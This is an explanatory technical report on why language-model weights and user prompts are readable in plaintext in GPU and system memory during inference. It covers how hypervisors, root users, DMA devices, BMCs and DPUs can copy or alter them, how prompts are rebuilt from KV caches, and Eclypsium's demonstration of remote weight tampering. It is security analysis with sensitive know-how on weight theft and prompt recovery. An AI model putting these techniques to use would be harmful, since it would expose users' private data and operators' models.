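# Why model weights and prompts are readable in GPU memory during inference, and who can read them

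## What disk and network encryption protect, and why a GPU needs plaintext

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. A language model needs its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, and prompts, the text that users send. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model without paying to train it. Prompts may contain medical notes, source code or a draft merger agreement. Operators therefore routinely encrypt weights and prompts on disk and on the network. But the chip that runs the model computes on plaintext, or unencrypted data, so while the model is running, anyone who can access the chip's memory can read the weights and prompts.

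### A rented inference server

A company that has trained a language model may rent computing power from a cloud provider to serve it. The provider's server has one or two CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system and most ordinary programs, with system memory beside them. Graphics processing units (GPUs) in the same server do the heavy arithmetic, carrying out thousands of multiplications at the same time. Each GPU has its own memory, which in data-centre GPUs is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the chip, and exchanges data with the CPU over a link called PCIe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's GPU security by IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with two 84-core CPUs and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory.

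The company often rents a virtual machine (VM) rather than the whole physical machine. A VM is a computer made out of software, with its own operating system and a share of the real hardware. A program called the hypervisor creates the VMs on a server, decides which memory and devices each one gets, and keeps them apart. Gu and colleagues gave a VM 64 GB of system memory and one of the eight GPUs. Assigning a physical GPU directly to one VM is called passthrough.

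The host is everything beneath the VM: the physical server, its firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware), its operating system and the hypervisor. "Administrator" can mean either the company's engineers, who have root (the account with unlimited rights) inside their own VM, or the provider's engineers, who have root on the host. Root inside a VM cannot see into the host, but the hypervisor allocates the VM's memory and, on an ordinary server, can read it. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, which the AI company wrote as background to its own protected hosting product, the host operating system, the hypervisor and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read a running workload's memory.

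### Where the keys are while the server runs

Security engineers sort data into three states. Data at rest sits on a disk, data in transit moves over a network, and data in use is in memory while a program works on it. Established encryption methods protect data in the first two states.

The company's weights file is stored on the disk as ciphertext, the scrambled output of a cipher. Linux servers commonly use a scheme called LUKS for this. This encryption protects the weights from somebody who pulls the drive out of the rack, or who buys it second-hand after the provider discards it, because that person gets the ciphertext without the key. But a running server has to decrypt every block it reads from the disk, so once somebody has unlocked the disk, the operating system keeps the key in system memory.

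Network traffic is usually encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS stops anyone who taps a cable or runs a router along the way from reading the traffic. The user's laptop agrees on a temporary key with the server, or with a machine that the same operator runs in front of it, and both ends keep a copy of the key in memory for as long as the connection lasts.

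So both keys are in the memory of the rented machine, and whoever controls the host can read that memory. They do not need the keys, because the server decrypts the weights to load them and the prompt to answer it, which puts the plaintext in memory the host can read. Red Hat, the Linux vendor, lists compromised hypervisors, malicious cloud administrators, memory dumps and the cloud provider itself among the threats that disk encryption and TLS do not protect against at this stage.

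Keeping the key in a key-management service or a tamper-resistant hardware module that the company controls does not change who can read the data once the server has it. The service or module either sends the key to the server or decrypts the data itself and sends back plaintext, so either the key or the plaintext ends up in the server's memory. The company does gain a useful record of every request and the ability to refuse later ones.

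The in-use gap is the period in which data is decrypted for computation, so that neither disk nor network encryption protects it. For a prompt, the gap may last seconds or minutes. For the weights, it lasts as long as the service is up, because reloading them for each token would be too slow. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a standard model uses practically all its weights for each token. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 GB. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware specifications of its test machines, including 3.35 TB a second for an H100's memory and 63 GB a second for a current PCIe link. At those speeds, reading the weights from GPU memory takes about 5 milliseconds per token, while fetching them over PCIe each time would take about 250, so operators load the weights once and leave them in GPU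 memory.

### Why the arithmetic units need plaintext

A GPU cannot compute directly on ciphertext in its memory if the data was encrypted with an ordinary cipher. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the products. The GPU's arithmetic units are circuits that output the product or sum of two numbers, so they give the right answer only if those numbers are unencrypted.

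A toy cipher makes the failure visible. Suppose that it hides a number by adding a secret number to it. The weight is 3 and its secret is 40, so the ciphertext is 43. The input is 5 and its secret is 70, so the ciphertext is 75. The correct product is 15. The GPU, given only the ciphertexts, computes

43 × 75 = 3,225.

That result is (3 + 40) × (5 + 70) = 15 + 210 + 200 + 2,800. The wanted product, 15, is added to three other terms. Somebody who knows the two secrets, 40 and 70, can subtract the 2,800, which is 40 × 70. But the 210 is 3 × 70 and the 200 is 40 × 5, so subtracting those requires already knowing the weight and the input, which the cipher was meant to hide. A model feeds each result into the next layer, so the error from this one multiplication would grow.

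Real ciphers are worse suited to computing on encrypted data than the toy cipher, whose output still looks like numbers. AES, the cipher behind most disk encryption and most TLS connections, outputs bits that don't behave as numbers under multiplication.

Gu and colleagues write that any code and data a GPU processes "must ultimately be in plaintext" in the GPU's memory at runtime. Some server CPUs can delay decryption slightly by encrypting a VM's memory, in what vendors call a confidential VM, with a small AES engine between the memory and the processor cores. The memory chips then hold ciphertext, but the cores still work on plaintext because the engine decrypts each piece of data on its way in. The literature is inconsistent on whether Nvidia's comparable setting, confidential GPU mode, also encrypts the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing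 Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that data stays encrypted there. They work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed while taking the security guarantee as given, so the account of Gu and colleagues, who studied the mechanism, deserves more weight. In either case, the GPU's arithmetic units receive plaintext.

### The exception: homomorphic encryption

The toy cipher supports addition but not multiplication. Adding 43 and 75 gives 118, and subtracting the two secrets, which total 110, leaves 8, the sum of 3 and 5. Homomorphic encryption uses ciphers that support both operations. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the secret key. The server does all its computation on ciphertext and returns a result that only the user can decrypt.

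Work on language models mostly uses a scheme called CKKS, which encodes a long list of numbers as a polynomial with very large coefficients and hides it under a small random error. Adding or multiplying two ciphertexts approximately adds or multiplies the hidden numbers. Each multiplication uses up some of the room in the coefficients, so after a fixed number of multiplications in a row, the server has to run a computationally intensive refresh called bootstrapping before it can continue.

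The ciphertexts are also much larger than the plaintext. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses settings under which a full-size ciphertext takes up about 29 MB and holds some 33,000 numbers, so a value that needs two bytes in plaintext can need nearly 900 bytes when encrypted. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 GB of unencrypted weights, but *Cerium* (2025), which presents a software framework for encrypted inference on several GPUs, describes it as a terabyte-scale workload.

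CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers around. A language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the server has to approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications that require more refreshes. Yu and colleagues found that computing these functions took more than 70% of the time an earlier system needed to produce a token. They compute some of the functions with a second homomorphic scheme that looks up results in an encrypted table, which makes the whole process 1.5 to 2.1 times faster.

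A model has to read the prompt before it can answer, and this step is slow under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). You and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B takes 94.5 seconds to read a private prompt of 128 tokens, about a hundred words, on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. On eight of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cards it takes 21.6 seconds, close to the 20 seconds they cite for Sylph, a specialised system. These are the newest timings and among the best. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, which was four and a half times faster than an earlier method on the same hardware.

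Those figures don't include the time to generate an answer. From timings of the separate parts, Yu and colleagues estimate that generating one encrypted token with Llama-3-8B, after 512 tokens of preceding text, takes 5.18 minutes on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100, or 2.28 hours on a CPU. At the A100 rate, a 300-token answer would take about 26 hours. In plaintext, an A100 needs at least about 8 milliseconds per token, the time it takes to read 16 GB of weights from memory, so the encrypted token takes roughly 40,000 times as long. The true ratio is somewhat lower because no real server quite reaches that minimum.

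*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gets better results with a version of Llama-2-7B by encrypting only the last 128 of up to 4,096 input tokens. This suits a long public document followed by a short private question. On eight RTX 4090 cards, the model takes 85 seconds to process the input and 33 seconds to generate each output token.

Earlier systems for encrypted inference also need the user's computer for every token, because choosing the next token and feeding it back in is hard under encryption. Kanpak and Unat built a system that runs the whole loop on the server (*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, 2026). On one H100, it takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each token after that with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with little more than a hundredth as many weights as Llama-3-8B.

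These numbers are falling quickly and may fall further, but even after another tenfold gain, producing an encrypted token would take thousands of times longer than producing a plain one. All of the measurements used models with at most eight billion weights. By contrast, confidential GPU mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion weights on a well-configured server.

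Systems of this kind hide the prompt from both the company renting the server and the cloud provider, but even a faster version would not hide the company's weights from the provider. Fan and colleagues leave the weights on the server in plaintext and state that they do not protect them. Yu and colleagues promise to keep the weights secret from the user, but not from whoever runs the machine. The company could encrypt the weights as well, but every multiplication of a weight by an input would then involve two ciphertexts instead of one, which takes even more computation.

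Anyone who serves a large model today therefore serves it from plaintext. To judge how exposed a deployment is, one has to know who can read the memory while the model runs. Knowing that the disks are encrypted and the connections use TLS helps little. If the company owns the server and keeps it in its own locked room, perhaps only a handful of its administrators can read the memory. On a rented server, the hypervisor can read it, as can everyone with root on the host and anyone who obtains the same rights.

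## Where weights and prompts lie unencrypted during one request

Weights and prompts take different routes through a server, and both leave plaintext in several places. Nvidia's documentation for protected inference servers lists the plaintext that such a server has to protect: weights, prompts, responses, the KV cache, intermediate tensors and request metadata. Intermediate tensors are arrays of numbers that a model computes while producing its answer, and the KV cache is a set of these numbers that the server keeps for later. To follow one request, suppose the company's model has 70 billion weights and runs on four H100s, and a user sends it a prompt of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words.

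### From the weights file to GPU memory

At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take 140 GB. Two 80 GB H100s could store the model, but would leave only 20 GB for users' prompts. With four H100s, each stores about 35 GB of weights. A common way to divide a model is to give each GPU a slice of every layer (one of the steps the model applies in turn), so no single GPU's memory contains the whole model.

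When the server starts, a loading program reads the weights file through the operating system, and the file arrives in system memory already decrypted. Linux usually keeps recently read file data in spare system memory, called the page cache, to avoid rereading the disk. A second plaintext copy of the weights, up to the full 140 GB, can therefore stay in system memory long after the weights are loaded onto the GPUs. If the company encrypts the file itself as well as the disk, the page cache contains only ciphertext, and the plaintext first appears in the loading program's own memory.

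The weights then pass through transfer buffers, regions of system memory that the operating system keeps in a fixed place so the GPU can read them directly. The program fills a buffer with part of the file, the GPU copies the contents over PCIe, and the program overwrites the buffer with the next part. Confidential GPU mode encrypts the data that passes through these buffers. Without it, Asad and Grunseid point out, the data is in plaintext on the interconnect as well as in host memory.

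Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured about 55 GB a second from system memory to an Nvidia B300, a newer GPU than the H100, with confidential mode switched off. At that rate, 140 GB would take about 2.5 seconds to cross a single link, or less than one second over four links in parallel. Reading the file from disk usually takes longer, so disk speed usually limits how fast the weights load. Even so, the weights are in the buffers only briefly, but they pass through again whenever the company restarts the server or adds another one.

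In GPU memory, where they then stay, the weights are ordinary numbers in the order that the serving software expects.

### From the TLS connection to the reply

The user's TLS connection often ends at a gateway, a machine that checks the user's account and passes the request on to the GPU server. The prompt is readable text in the gateway's memory and again in the GPU server's system memory, where the web server, the request queue and the inference program may each keep a copy. At about four bytes per token, the prompt takes up some 32 KB, and a search for ordinary words would find it. A gateway that logs full requests also writes a copy to disk, and that copy can outlast the ones in memory. Nvidia's design makes this layer responsible for keeping prompts and responses out of logs and traces.

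A tokeniser, a program that usually runs on the CPU, turns the prompt text into token IDs. Each ID is a position in a fixed vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3 models. The vocabulary file comes with the model, and anyone who has it can turn the IDs back into text.

The IDs cross PCIe to the GPUs, where the model replaces each one with a list of numbers, 8,192 of them in the 70-billion-weight Llama. Each layer in turn changes these lists, which are called activations or hidden states. At two bytes per number, the activations for the whole prompt take up 131 MB, which the GPUs overwrite as the model works through its layers. Because each GPU holds only a slice of every layer, the GPUs exchange partial results over direct links called NVLink. This traffic is also in plaintext unless confidential mode encrypts it.

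Each layer also computes two more lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of all the earlier ones to work out how much each matters, then mixes in their values accordingly. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again for each new token.

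After the last layer, the model outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving software picks a token and sends its ID back over PCIe to the CPU, which converts it to text. The TLS software then encrypts that text for the user, but the reply also builds up as plaintext in system memory. The KV cache stores the keys and values for the reply's tokens alongside those for the prompt.

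### The size of the KV cache

Meta's paper on the model family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the 70-billion-weight version 80 layers and 8 key-value heads. A head is a part of a layer that does its own comparing and mixing. The paper also lists 64 attention heads and activations of 8,192 numbers, which makes 128 numbers per head, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) states the same figure directly. For each token, the cache takes up

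2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

The first 2 is for the key and the value, and the last 2 is for the two bytes each number needs. An 8,000-token prompt takes up about 2.6 GB, around 80,000 times as much as its 32 KB of text. It would take up 21 GB if each attention head had its own keys and values instead of eight heads sharing each set. On four GPUs, each GPU typically stores two of the eight key-value heads, or about 0.66 GB.

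### How long the copies last

| Copy | Place | Size in the example | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPU memory | 140 GB | As long as the service runs |
| Weights in the page cache | System memory | Up to 140 GB | Until other programs need the space |
| Prompt as text or token IDs | System memory | Tens of KB per copy | The request, and until something overwrites the copy |
| Activations | GPU memory | Up to 131 MB at a time | Typically milliseconds per layer |
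| KV cache | GPU memory | 2.6 GB | The request, or longer with prefix caching |
| Offloaded KV cache | System memory or storage | 2.6 GB | Until the server needs the space or an expiry rule applies |

A prompt can stay in memory after its request ends because many requests begin with the same text. A user who asks a second question about a long contract sends the contract again, and a company may put the same instructions in front of every prompt. With prefix caching, the server keeps the keys and values of finished requests and reuses them when a new request starts with the same tokens. When GPU memory fills up, the server can offload older keys and values, moving them to system memory or to a storage pool that several servers share.

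On the four H100s, the weights leave 180 GB free, enough for the caches of at most 68 prompts of 8,000 tokens. The B300 server that Yin and Wang tested had about 3 TB of system memory, which could store the caches of more than a thousand such prompts. If one new prompt of that length arrived every second, the oldest would stay in memory about 20 minutes. On a quiet server, a prompt could stay there for days.

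*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that services almost always process, transmit and store KV caches in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow down replies. An operator who encrypts every disk and user connection may therefore still have users' conversations unencrypted in a cache pool.

Sharing caches between users also creates a risk that doesn't come from the host. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an ordinary customer can send guesses at another user's prompt and watch for signs that the server reused a stored cache, such as a faster reply. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical because common serving software reuses only whole blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once. Their argument holds for random guesses, but someone who knows all of a form letter except one name has far fewer possibilities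 to try.

### Rebuilding a prompt from the cache

Someone who controls the host while a request is running can look for the prompt's text in system memory. Rebuilding the prompt from the KV cache is useful to someone who has only a copy of GPU memory or access to a cache pool, or when the text is gone but the cache remains.

Anyone who has the model's weights can usually recover the prompt from a stolen cache. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the first layer of most current models, a token's value depends only on the token and the weights. An attacker can therefore compute the value of every token in the vocabulary and look up each stolen value among them. In the 70-billion-weight model, the first layer's values for the 8,000-token prompt take up only 16 MB of the 2.6 GB cache, and those should be enough to recover the prompt.

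In deeper layers, each entry also depends on the tokens before it. Luo and colleagues tested whether a provider with both the cache and the weights could still recover the prompt, using 1,000 samples of real chats and seven models with one to eight billion weights. Their strongest method guesses one token at a time by running candidates through a local copy of the model and keeping the one whose cache entry matches. When the local copy had exactly the same weights as the target, and they had first calibrated the method on known prompts, the cache from any single layer was enough to recover the prompt. Five models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

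The attackers' scores depended heavily on which weights they had. Against a fine-tuned model (one that somebody has trained further for a new purpose), attackers with only the original model's weights scored 0.89 on the first layer, 0.26 on a middle layer and 0.76 on the last. With the weights of a separately trained model, they scored below 0.1. Keeping a model secret might therefore help protect a company if a thief obtained only its cache pool, but it doesn't help against the host, because the exact weights are in the same GPU memory as the cache.

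Luo and colleagues also fed a stolen cache back into the model and told it to repeat the previous content. The average score was only 0.58, but that is enough to reveal the gist of many prompts. The attack requires the cache from every layer but no guessing.

Hidden states can also reveal the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state, even after the last layer. Using the weights and one layer's hidden states at every position, they recovered without error 100 prompts of 20 tokens with GPT-2 Small, and 50 prompts of 10 tokens each with compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each on an A100. At that rate per token, an 8,000-token prompt would take about five days.

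The hidden states after the last layer are enough to recover short prompts, at least in a small model. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used them to reconstruct 10-token prompts from GPT-2. The share they got exactly right rose from 66.9% to 97.5% as the method considered more candidates.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prompts. With access to the weights, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. They recovered none of the long prompts word for word, but an inexact copy of a medical history can still do harm. On Llama-2, with prompts of at most 63 tokens, they recovered 53% of the prompts exactly from the second layer and 4% from the last. Without the weights, they trained a separate model to translate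 hidden states back into text, which required seeing the hidden states that the target model produced for their own prompts. This model scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

These results matter most where a system stores hidden states or sends them to another machine. Someone who copies GPU memory at a random moment will find hidden states only for the layers and tokens being processed then, whereas the KV cache covers the whole conversation.

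Luo and colleagues proposed KV-Cloak, a defence with much less overhead than encryption. It scrambles each block of the cache with secret matrices and shuffles the order of the tokens inside it, mostly adding less than 1% to response times. Yi and colleagues worked out the secrets by sending prompts that repeated a single token. A block of 16 tokens normally has about 21 trillion possible orders, but shuffling identical entries changes nothing, so these prompts left only 16 distinguishable versions of each block to try.

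They then recovered every token of 3,000 real prompts across eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The tokens came out unordered within each block, but a language model reordered them well enough to convey most of the meaning. In a separate test with made-up passwords, card numbers and similar data, they picked the right value out of 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

Yi and colleagues assume the attacker is an infrastructure operator who can read an offloaded cache pool and whose own prompts are processed with the same secret settings as the victim's. They did not measure how often real deployments share settings this way. When they changed the secret settings without repeating the calibration, recovery fell to 0.4%. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. Yi and colleagues recommend standard authenticated encryption for stored caches instead, which would protect the pool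 but not a cache in use.

### Memory that nobody has cleared

Freeing memory usually only marks the space as available, and the old data stays until something erases or overwrites it. Serving software typically reserves a large part of GPU memory when it starts and allocates it to requests in blocks. When a request ends, its blocks generally return to the pool with the keys and values still in them. So even with prefix caching switched off, data from finished conversations can remain in GPU memory until later requests overwrite it.

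Data left in GPU memory can also pass from one program to another. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that GPUs from several makers did not clear their local memory, a small, fast working area on the chip, before the next program used it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, another program could collect about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of work, or 181 MB over one query to a model with seven billion weights. That was enough to reconstruct the model's reply with high accuracy. The attack only worked on open models, because the attacker needed the weights to recompute the model's last step.

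The attacker in this case was another local program rather than the host, perhaps one belonging to a different user or running in a different container on the same machine. It needed only permission to run computations on the GPU. The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Nvidia and Arm told the researchers that their devices were not affected, and earlier studies of similar leaks on Nvidia GPUs may be the reason.

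By 1 February 2024, Imagination had released a fix and Qualcomm had patched some devices. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but the M2 MacBook Air still appeared vulnerable, and AMD was still looking into solutions.

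## How a hypervisor, root operator or management processor reaches GPU memory

The program in *LeftoverLocals* had no special rights and could collect only data that other programs had left behind. Someone with more control over the server can read the weights and prompts while the model is using them, and can usually change them too. That person might have root on the machine that runs the model, control the hypervisor underneath it, control a management processor built into the server, or have physical access to the hardware.

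### Root on the machine that runs the model

If the company rents a VM, its own engineers have root on it. On a bare-metal server, which runs the model without a hypervisor, whoever administers the physical machine has root.

An operating system normally keeps programs out of each other's memory, but Linux lets root read the system memory of any running program. The inference program's memory contains prompts, token IDs and replies. Root needs an extra step to read GPU memory, because programs access it through the GPU driver, the part of the operating system that controls the card. The driver gives each program its own set of GPU addresses, so one user's program can't normally read another's data. Root can get around this by taking control of the inference program and using its access, or by replacing the driver with a version that doesn't enforce the separation.

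Standard developer tools offer much the same access. Nvidia provides a debugger that pauses a program on the GPU and displays its memory. It also provides a checkpointing tool that copies a program's GPU memory into system memory so that an operator can stop the program and resume it later. Both have legitimate uses, such as finding out why a model has started producing nonsense, but anyone with the rights to use them on the inference program can also use them to copy the weights.

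Copying this way is fast because the GPU moves the data itself. If copying the weights out is about as fast as loading them, the 35 GB on each of the company's four H100s would reach system memory in less than a second.

Root can also overwrite weights. An ordinary GPU cannot detect whether a weight has changed since training. Data-centre GPUs store error-correcting codes with their data to catch accidental bit flips, but these codes cannot detect an overwritten weight, because the memory controller computes a new code when a program writes a new value.

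The main obstacles for a root operator are operating system settings. Linux's lockdown mode stops even root from loading unsigned drivers or accessing a device's registers directly, and a separate setting disables debuggers. Many servers don't use these settings, and whoever controls how the machine boots can turn them off. That requires a restart, which interrupts the service and may attract attention.

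Many operators run the model in a container, a package that isolates a program and its files from the rest of the machine. Root inside a container usually has limited rights, but all the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, so root on the machine itself can see into all of them.

Protecting the VM from its host doesn't change what root can do inside it. Gu and colleagues note that even in confidential GPU mode, the VM holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and has full rights to configure the GPU. Anyone who takes over the VM therefore also undermines the GPU's protection.

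### The hypervisor beneath a passthrough GPU

The cloud provider's engineers usually have no account inside the company's VM, but they can reach its data through the hypervisor. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read all of the VM's system memory because it maintains the table that translates the VM's addresses into physical ones. Virtualisation software has a standard function for writing a VM's memory to a file, which engineers use to diagnose crashes.

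Such a file could contain the prompts, keys, page cache and transfer buffers in memory at that moment. The provider already has the encrypted disk, so with the disk key it could decrypt the whole weights file without accessing the GPU.

The hypervisor can also reach GPU memory directly. When a server starts, its firmware gives each PCIe device one or more ranges of physical addresses. Engineers call these ranges BARs, after the base address registers in the device that record where they begin. When the CPU reads an address in one of these ranges, the request goes over PCIe to the device instead of to system memory. An Nvidia GPU has one BAR for the control registers that the driver uses to operate the chip, and another that is a window into GPU memory. On many older and consumer cards, this window covers only 256 MB at a time, but on an H100 it is large enough to cover all 80 GB.

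Outside confidential mode, host administrators can freely access the GPU's memory through these BARs, according to Gu and colleagues. Assigning the GPU to a VM by passthrough doesn't prevent this access. The host first detaches its own driver from the card. The hypervisor then adds the GPU's BARs to the VM's address table, so that the driver inside the VM can operate the card directly, at nearly full speed. The host also restricts the GPU's DMA (direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes memory without the CPU handling each transfer) to that VM's memory.

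These steps prevent other customers from using the GPU, because no other VM has the card's addresses in its table. But the host still has access to those addresses. The hypervisor can map the same range for itself, and it can take the GPU back at any time. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker on the host can detach and reattach GPUs, move them from one VM to another and replace their firmware. If an ordinary GPU's memory isn't cleared during such a move, the new VM could read data left by the old one.

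Reading through a BAR is much slower than having the GPU copy its own memory, because the CPU has to wait roughly a microsecond for each reply over PCIe. At 8 bytes per reply, the CPU reads about 8 MB a second and needs about 73 minutes to copy the 35 GB of weights from one GPU. At 64 bytes per reply, it needs about nine minutes. The weights don't change while the service is running, so even a slow read produces a correct copy.

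The KV cache changes, but someone who wants a particular prompt needs only a small part of it. The first layer's values for the 8,000-token prompt take up about 4 MB on each of the four GPUs, which the CPU could read in half a second at the slower rate. Finding them is harder, because the serving software scatters the cache across memory in blocks and keeps its own record of which block belongs to which request. That record is usually in system memory, which the hypervisor can also read.

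The hypervisor can write wherever it can read. It can change weights through the BAR, or gain root inside the VM by changing the VM's operating system in memory. Firmware below the hypervisor can have similar powers. Gu and colleagues list the boot firmware and System Management Mode among the things an attacker may control. System Management Mode is a CPU mode in which firmware can interrupt everything else on the machine, including the hypervisor.

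On an ordinary server, the hardware doesn't stop the hypervisor from accessing the VM or its GPU. The company depends on the provider to restrict who can log in to the host and what software runs there. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says, as Cohere and Red Hat do, that model owners can't trust the host with their model.

### DMA by other devices, and what the IOMMU stops

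Network cards, disk controllers and GPUs all use DMA because having the CPU copy every byte would be slow. The operating system's memory permissions apply to programs running on the CPU, so they don't restrict a device. Without another check, a malicious or compromised device could read and write all of the server's system memory.

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware between the devices and system memory, provides that check. The host's operating system or hypervisor gives it a table for each device listing the memory the device may use, and the IOMMU rejects requests for any other address. The host uses this to confine a passthrough GPU to the memory of one VM.

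| Type of access | Does a correctly configured IOMMU stop it? |
|---|---|
| A device reads system memory outside its own table | Yes |
| A device reads a buffer that the operating system assigned to it | No |
| The hypervisor reads a VM's memory or a GPU's BAR from the CPU | No, because the IOMMU checks only devices |
| A device reads a GPU's BAR through a shared PCIe switch | Only if the switch sends the request up to the IOMMU |
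| Someone records the signals on a PCIe link | No |

The hypervisor writes the IOMMU's page tables, so the IOMMU can't protect a VM from the hypervisor. Even if the hypervisor couldn't change those tables, it could still read memory through the CPU.

A device that shares a PCIe switch with a GPU can sometimes access GPU memory directly. Large GPU servers use this deliberately so that a network card can read data through the GPU's BAR and send it to another server without going through system memory. If both devices sit below the same switch, the request may never reach the IOMMU. A feature called Access Control Services can make the switch send such requests up to the IOMMU for checking, but operators of bare-metal GPU clusters often turn it off because the longer route slows transfers. On a server set up this way, a compromised device below the same switch might be able to read GPU memory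 even though the IOMMU protects system memory.

Some servers don't use the IOMMU. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two research teams independently attacked Nvidia's Ampere-generation cards with Rowhammer, which reads the same rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The teams flipped bits in the cards' memory and used the errors to gain full control of the CPU's memory, and so of the host. The attacks required the IOMMU to be disabled, which the report describes as the default in BIOS (firmware) settings.

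That default probably matters more to a company that runs its model on bare metal and has never checked the setting than to a cloud that rents out VMs with passthrough GPUs, since passthrough normally requires the IOMMU. Linux also lets an operator keep the IOMMU on for VMs while exempting the host's own devices, again for speed. The host's disk controller or network card can then reach all of system memory, including every VM's memory.

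### Management processors

A modern server contains several smaller computers, each with its own processor, memory and software. Two matter most here because an administrator can log in to them over a network and they have extensive control over the server.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets an administrator manage a server remotely, even when its main operating system has crashed or the machine is switched off. It can turn the power on and off, show the screen, install firmware and boot the server from a different disk image. An attacker who controls it could usually gain root by loading a modified operating system. Gu and colleagues also list the BMC as one way an attacker on the host could change a GPU's configuration. Some BMCs can access the server's system memory through DMA.

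Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* claims that an attacker could remotely exploit vulnerabilities to put a lasting backdoor in the BMC of an Nvidia DGX server, and could then control all software on the server, including language models, training data and results. Eclypsium is a firmware security company, and the document announces its own product for checking such servers. The claim is plausible for a server whose BMC can replace the boot software, but how much the backdoor could do would depend on what the server verifies when it starts.

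A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with a full computer on it. Cloud providers use DPUs to take networking, storage and security tasks off the main CPU. Nvidia's DPU, BlueField, runs its own operating system on an Arm processor. According to Nvidia's documentation, the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 run by default in a mode in which the Arm processor controls what the host can do with the card. All traffic between the host and the network initially passes through that processor, so someone who controls the DPU can see any prompt that travels unencrypted between the gateway and the GPU server.

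Nvidia points out that because the DPU is independent of the host, monitoring on the DPU keeps working even if an attacker takes over the host and disables its security software. One of Nvidia's monitoring products, DOCA Argus, uses DMA to read the host's memory from the DPU and look for signs of an attack. So on some servers, the operator has deliberately given the DPU access to the memory that contains the prompts. The same access would be valuable to anyone who took over the DPU.

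DPUs have also had security flaws. In the talk *Bootkit in Front of a Bootkit*, Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, presented a way to bypass the BlueField-3's secure boot, which is meant to stop a computer from starting software without a valid signature. He used the bypass to build what the talk's abstract calls the first known DPU bootkit, a malicious program that loads before the operating system, and then launched a DMA attack on the host from the DPU.

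### Eclypsium's demonstration on an Nvidia platform

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what such access could do to a running language model. It tampered with the model's weights remotely and greatly increased the probability that the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the model on the tampered hardware told a user who asked about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. CNN reported these details in a story that Scripps News republished.

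The attacker generally needs network access to the server's DPU or BMC. Operators usually keep those interfaces on a separate management network, though attackers can exploit BMC vulnerabilities to get into it. Certain security settings also have to be disabled. Under these conditions, an attacker with access to the DPU can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. According to the researchers, the attack takes less than a minute, presumably not counting the time needed to break into the management network, and the user notices nothing.

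CNN's report doesn't name the settings, but Nvidia's spokesperson said that strong memory access protections can block the attack path. The obvious protection against a DMA attack is the IOMMU, so the demonstration probably ran on a server with the IOMMU off or with settings that exempted the DPU.

The report also doesn't specify whether Eclypsium altered the CPU's system memory or the memory on the GPU, and mentions only "the machine's memory". System memory seems more likely, since DMA from a DPU normally goes there and it holds the host's code. But once the weights are in GPU memory, changing a leftover copy in the page cache has no effect until the server reloads the model. An attacker who could write only to system memory would have to change the weights before they were loaded, or change the inference program or driver so that it altered them in the GPU. Writing directly to GPU memory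 would require a path from the DPU to the GPU's BAR, and an operator who turned on the IOMMU to protect system memory wouldn't necessarily have closed that path.

In both cases, the weights file on disk can stay unchanged, so checking it against a known fingerprint would not reveal the tampering. Restarting the server could remove both the altered weights and the evidence. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the tampering as outside the view of traditional security controls. To detect it, the company would have to check the copy in memory or notice that the model's answers had changed.

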